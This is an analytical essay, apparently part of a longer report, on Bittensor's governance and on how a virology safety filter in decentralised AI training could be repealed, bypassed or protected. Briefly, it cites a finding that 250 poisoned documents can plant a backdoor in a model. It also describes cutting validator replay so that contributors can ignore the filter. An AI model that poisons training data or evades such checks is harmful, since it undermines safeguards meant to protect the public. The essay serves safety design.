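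In an older Bittensor design, a proposal from the Triumvirate also needed a majority in a Senate of the largest validators. Bittensor has since removed the Senate's vote from the code, so those validators no longer have a formal say.

They still have a lot of informal influence, because stake determines whose scores count on each subnet. Lui and Sun found that the richest 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of a subnet's stake and collected about 24% of its rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. These figures, like Lui and Sun's others, predate Bittensor's change of reward system.

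On Bittensor, the owner of a training subnet could write a safety rule into the scoring code that validators run, or the Triumvirate could write one into the chain. In April 2026, Bittensor's co-founder and its best-known training team fell out over who really controls the subnets and the chain.

### The Covenant AI dispute

Covenant AI, which had just presented Covenant-72B, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his central allegation, that co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI in four ways:

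- suspending emissions to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete
- selling tokens, visibly and in large amounts, at moments of conflict

Steeves replied the next day that "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all their contributors' rewards. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected emissions just as any other holder's sales would. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not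 respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. It recovered to $294 and later fell to about $262.

The two accounts of the emissions conflict less than they seem to, because the chain was then still paying subnets according to net staking. Selling a subnet's token therefore reduced its pay, and a large holder could reduce it noticeably without any special power. The allegation about the Triumvirate is harder to judge. Two signatures could have changed the emission rules, and the foundation that Steeves helped to start chose the signatories, but neither fact shows that the signatories take his orders.

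The points both sides accept matter more for a safety rule than the unproven part. A subnet that adopted an unpopular filter could lose income if one wealthy holder sold tokens, and two people could change the rules of the whole chain.

### Locks that decide who owns a subnet

Steeves thought the dispute exposed a different weakness, which was that a subnet's owner could never lose the position. He told a community call, described in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, that Covenant AI could leave and still collect the owner's 18% of emissions. His remedy was *conviction*, a score that holders earn by locking a subnet's tokens for a long time. Holders can credit their score to the current owner or to a challenger.

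At first, the locks could not transfer ownership, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*. They gained that power in July 2026. Under the original rule, as Arbos (2026) explains in *The V431 Upgrade*, the participant with the most conviction became a subnet's owner once the subnet was more than a year old and its holders' total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens.

Under that rule, everybody's locks counted towards the 10%, so the owner's defensive locks could help a challenger reach it. Another upgrade then accidentally made takeovers cheaper by leaving some tokens out of the total. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026) confirms that a stricter rule took effect on 14 August. A challenger now needs conviction credited to one key that exceeds 18% of the eligible tokens, and must also beat the owner.

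Conviction builds up gradually. If a challenger permanently locks a share $x$ of the eligible tokens, the conviction after $t$ days is roughly

$$c(t) = x\,\big(1 - e^{-t/43}\big)$$

A challenger has to lock about 28.5% of the tokens to reach 18% in 43 days, or about 21% to reach it in 86 days. The owner's locks count in full immediately, so an attentive owner can see a challenge coming and lock enough to defeat it.

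Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) calculates the cost of buying the necessary tokens on each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median was 3,915 TAO, or about $1.1 million at a price of $285 per TAO. Five subnets would have cost less than 1,000 TAO. On 21 others, the trading pool held too few tokens. No challenger was ahead of the owner on any of the 88.

The community's biggest worry on the call was a wealthy saboteur. Steeves answered that the attack would be unprofitable, because other holders could sell while the attacker's tokens were still locked, and validators could refuse to follow the new owner. That should deter an attacker who wants to make money from the subnet, but a customer who wants a biology model without its filter might accept the lost tokens as the price of the model. The customer would still need validators to run his code, but some might do so to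 keep their income after the change of owner.

A critic called Striker argued that the scheme is unfair to founders and easy to get around. He said in TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search* that a lock no longer proves commitment if traders can bet against a subnet's token, presumably because gains on the bet would offset losses on the locked tokens. Bittensor plans to allow such bets.

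Conviction protects whatever policy the owner has. An owner can use the advantage it gives to defend the filter against a buyer, or to resist holders who want the filter back after the owner has dropped it.

### The two-stage system that has not started

Bittensor has also designed a replacement for sudo. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, states that the system is not yet running on the main network. Bittensor's *Releases* does not include it among the upgrades listed up to October or the upcoming ones. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), last edited on 19 June, incorrectly described it as live from 24 June 2026.

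Meanwhile, the old procedure has continued. At the end of August, RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* announced an upgrade that would take effect as soon as the Triumvirate signed. Anyone could rebuild the code and check that it matched what the Triumvirate was about to approve, but outsiders had no vote on the upgrade.

In the planned system, one of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change, and the Triumvirate has seven days to consider it. If two of its three members agree, the change goes to a review by the 16 subnet owners whose best subnets have the highest token prices and the top 16 validators by stake. This makes at most 32 voters, since some people may belong to both groups.

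The review lasts 24 hours but can extend to two days as objections come in. If at least 75% of the voters approve, the change takes effect in the next block. If at least 51% object, the system cancels it. Otherwise, the change takes effect when the review ends, so a reviewer who doesn't vote in effect consents.

The design would stop an attack like Beanstalk's, because someone who borrowed a billion dollars' worth of TAO for one transaction would gain nothing. The chain ranks validators by a moving average of their stake, in which each new sample counts for 2%. At about seven samples a day, newly bought tokens would take around five days to reach half their weight, and a newcomer has to wait about 30 days to become eligible. The chain also fixes the list of voters when a review opens.

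It is much less clear that the system would restrain insiders. Until Bittensor fills the reviewers' seats, the review "offers no additional check on the Triumvirate". An earlier plan in Bittensor's roadmap would have let each group of reviewers replace one Triumvirate member every six months. In the August version, Triumvirate members change only through the same two-stage procedure, which cannot begin without the Triumvirate's approval.

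### Repealing a virology filter

Suppose Bittensor adopted a rule that the chain pays a training subnet only if its contributors use the virology filter, and some token holders then decided the filter was making their models worse. The table shows what it would take to repeal the rule, assuming all 32 reviewers are different people. The first row shows the simpler case where the filter exists only in one subnet's code.

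| Where the rule stands | Who has to act | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| In a subnet's scoring code | The owner, and validators willing to run the new version | No fixed delay |
| In the chain's code, today | Two of three keyholders | As soon as they sign |
| Planned system, strong support | A proposer, two Triumvirate members and 24 reviewers | The next block, about 12 seconds after the last vote |
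| Planned system, little interest | A proposer and two Triumvirate members | 24 hours after the Triumvirate's approval |
| Planned system, 16 reviewers object | A proposer and two Triumvirate members | At most two days after the approval |

The repeal would go through even if half the reviewers objected, because cancelling it takes 17 of the 32. The process would last nine days if the Triumvirate used its full seven and the review its full two.

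Bittensor can reinstate a suspended rule just as quickly, but that would not undo the training done during the suspension. At the pace of Covenant-72B's run, a network completes about 68 rounds a day. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit into a small part of one contributor's work in a single round. If the network publishes its checkpoints, people will have copies of the unfiltered model before anyone can restore the filter.

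The reviewers have little financial reason to object, because all of them own subnets or hold a large stake and so benefit when token prices rise. Nobody represents people outside the network whom a dangerous model might harm. Reviewers may well care about those people, but the system doesn't select or pay them for doing so.

The same concentrated power could also serve safety. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that Steeves's roadmap would let the proposers vote to disable emissions on subnets that clearly abuse the system. A subnet training a model to help people make viruses spread might qualify. But Dare accused Steeves of using this same power against Covenant AI, and the same few people would decide what counts as abuse.

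### Insiders or buyers

A network can therefore lose its filter whether a small group or all token holders control the rule. A small group that can protect the rule from hostile buyers can also drop it, under pressure or for profit. If all token holders can vote on the rule, somebody can buy, borrow or rent enough votes to remove it. Beanstalk and Indexed Finance both moved control from token holders to a few signatories after attackers had used the vote.

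The most practical defense is to make the rule harder to weaken than to strengthen. A network could let a simple majority tighten the filter within a day, but require 80% of the votes and 90 days' notice to loosen it. Anyone buying tokens to weaken the rule would need far more of them and would have to hold them for months in public view. Insiders couldn't loosen the filter overnight, and contributors who objected could leave before the change. But a filter that excluded too much would also stay in place for at least 90 days. If it mistakenly excluded all papers on vaccines, for instance, the network would have to train without them or stop training.

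Such a rule has to cover every change that could weaken enforcement. A case on Cardano, a blockchain with several voting bodies, shows how a narrower approval requirement can fail. In September 2026, a proposal combined a cut in the minimum fee that block producers charge with some technical changes. Producers with 34.5% of the relevant stake supported it, short of the 51% it needed. According to DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own*, the proposer soon refiled the fee cut by itself, as a kind of change that producers don't vote on. Cardano's rules allowed this. In a training network, somebody who couldn't repeal the filter might instead cut the share of rounds that validators replay from 5% to 0.05%. Ines could then ignore the filter even though it was still in force.

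A network could also give a veto to people who don't profit from its tokens, such as a panel of biosecurity researchers. If the panel can only block changes, someone who bribes its members would still have to win the vote to repeal the filter. However, the panel could also block necessary repairs, and if token holders appoint its members, someone who buys control of the vote can replace the panel first.

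Shielded Labs' *Governance Overview* describes another arrangement, used by the Zcash blockchain. Coin holders and community panels vote on proposed changes, but the votes are not binding. A change takes effect only when the people who run the network choose to install the new software, so nobody can force a change just by buying a large number of coins. This would help a training network keep its safety filter if most of its validators and contributors wanted it, but they would probably install a version without the filter if it lowered their income.

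### Rules that nobody can amend

The most radical option is to put the rule in a smart contract that no vote or key can change. Tornado Cash is the best evidence that this can work. The attacker who took over its governance in May 2023 could take tokens that voters had locked up, but could not alter the pools that held users' deposits, because nobody had the power to change those contracts.

Indexed Finance nearly used the same idea against an attacker. In November 2023, a second attacker had enough votes to seize the tokens that the project still controlled. The community had already proposed handing control to a contract that nobody could operate, which would have locked the tokens permanently. Voting on the proposal had opened before the attacker bought in, so the attacker could not block it. Neither side wanted the tokens locked, and the attacker settled for about $10,000.

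A training filter is harder to make unchangeable than a pool of deposits. The pool pays whoever presents a valid key, so its rule can be fully specified in advance. A filter depends on what counts as dangerous, which changes as biologists publish new work. If the classifier couldn't be updated, contributors would also have years to learn which wordings it misses.

The network could freeze only part of the rule. For example, an unalterable contract might keep a list of fingerprints of forbidden documents that people can add to but not remove from. Validators would compare every training batch with the list. An attacker who won a vote could not unban any listed document, but could permanently ban millions of harmless ones, until hardly any biology text was left to train on. Limiting additions to 1,000 documents a month would slow such sabotage, but it would also slow the response to a newly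 discovered danger.

Users can override unalterable code if enough of them agree to change the chain it runs on. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a fault in the contract of The DAO, the first large organisation of this kind, and took about $50 million. The contract had no procedure for undoing a withdrawal, but most of Ethereum's users then adopted a version of the chain that reversed the theft. A minority kept the original, now called Ethereum Classic.

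Most people would probably call that a good use of the power, since it returned stolen money. A network's members could also use it to remove a permanent filter. They would have to do so openly and persuade validators, exchanges and contributors to move with them, which is much harder than winning one vote with 7% of the tokens. But if nearly all of them earn more without the filter, they have a strong reason to try.
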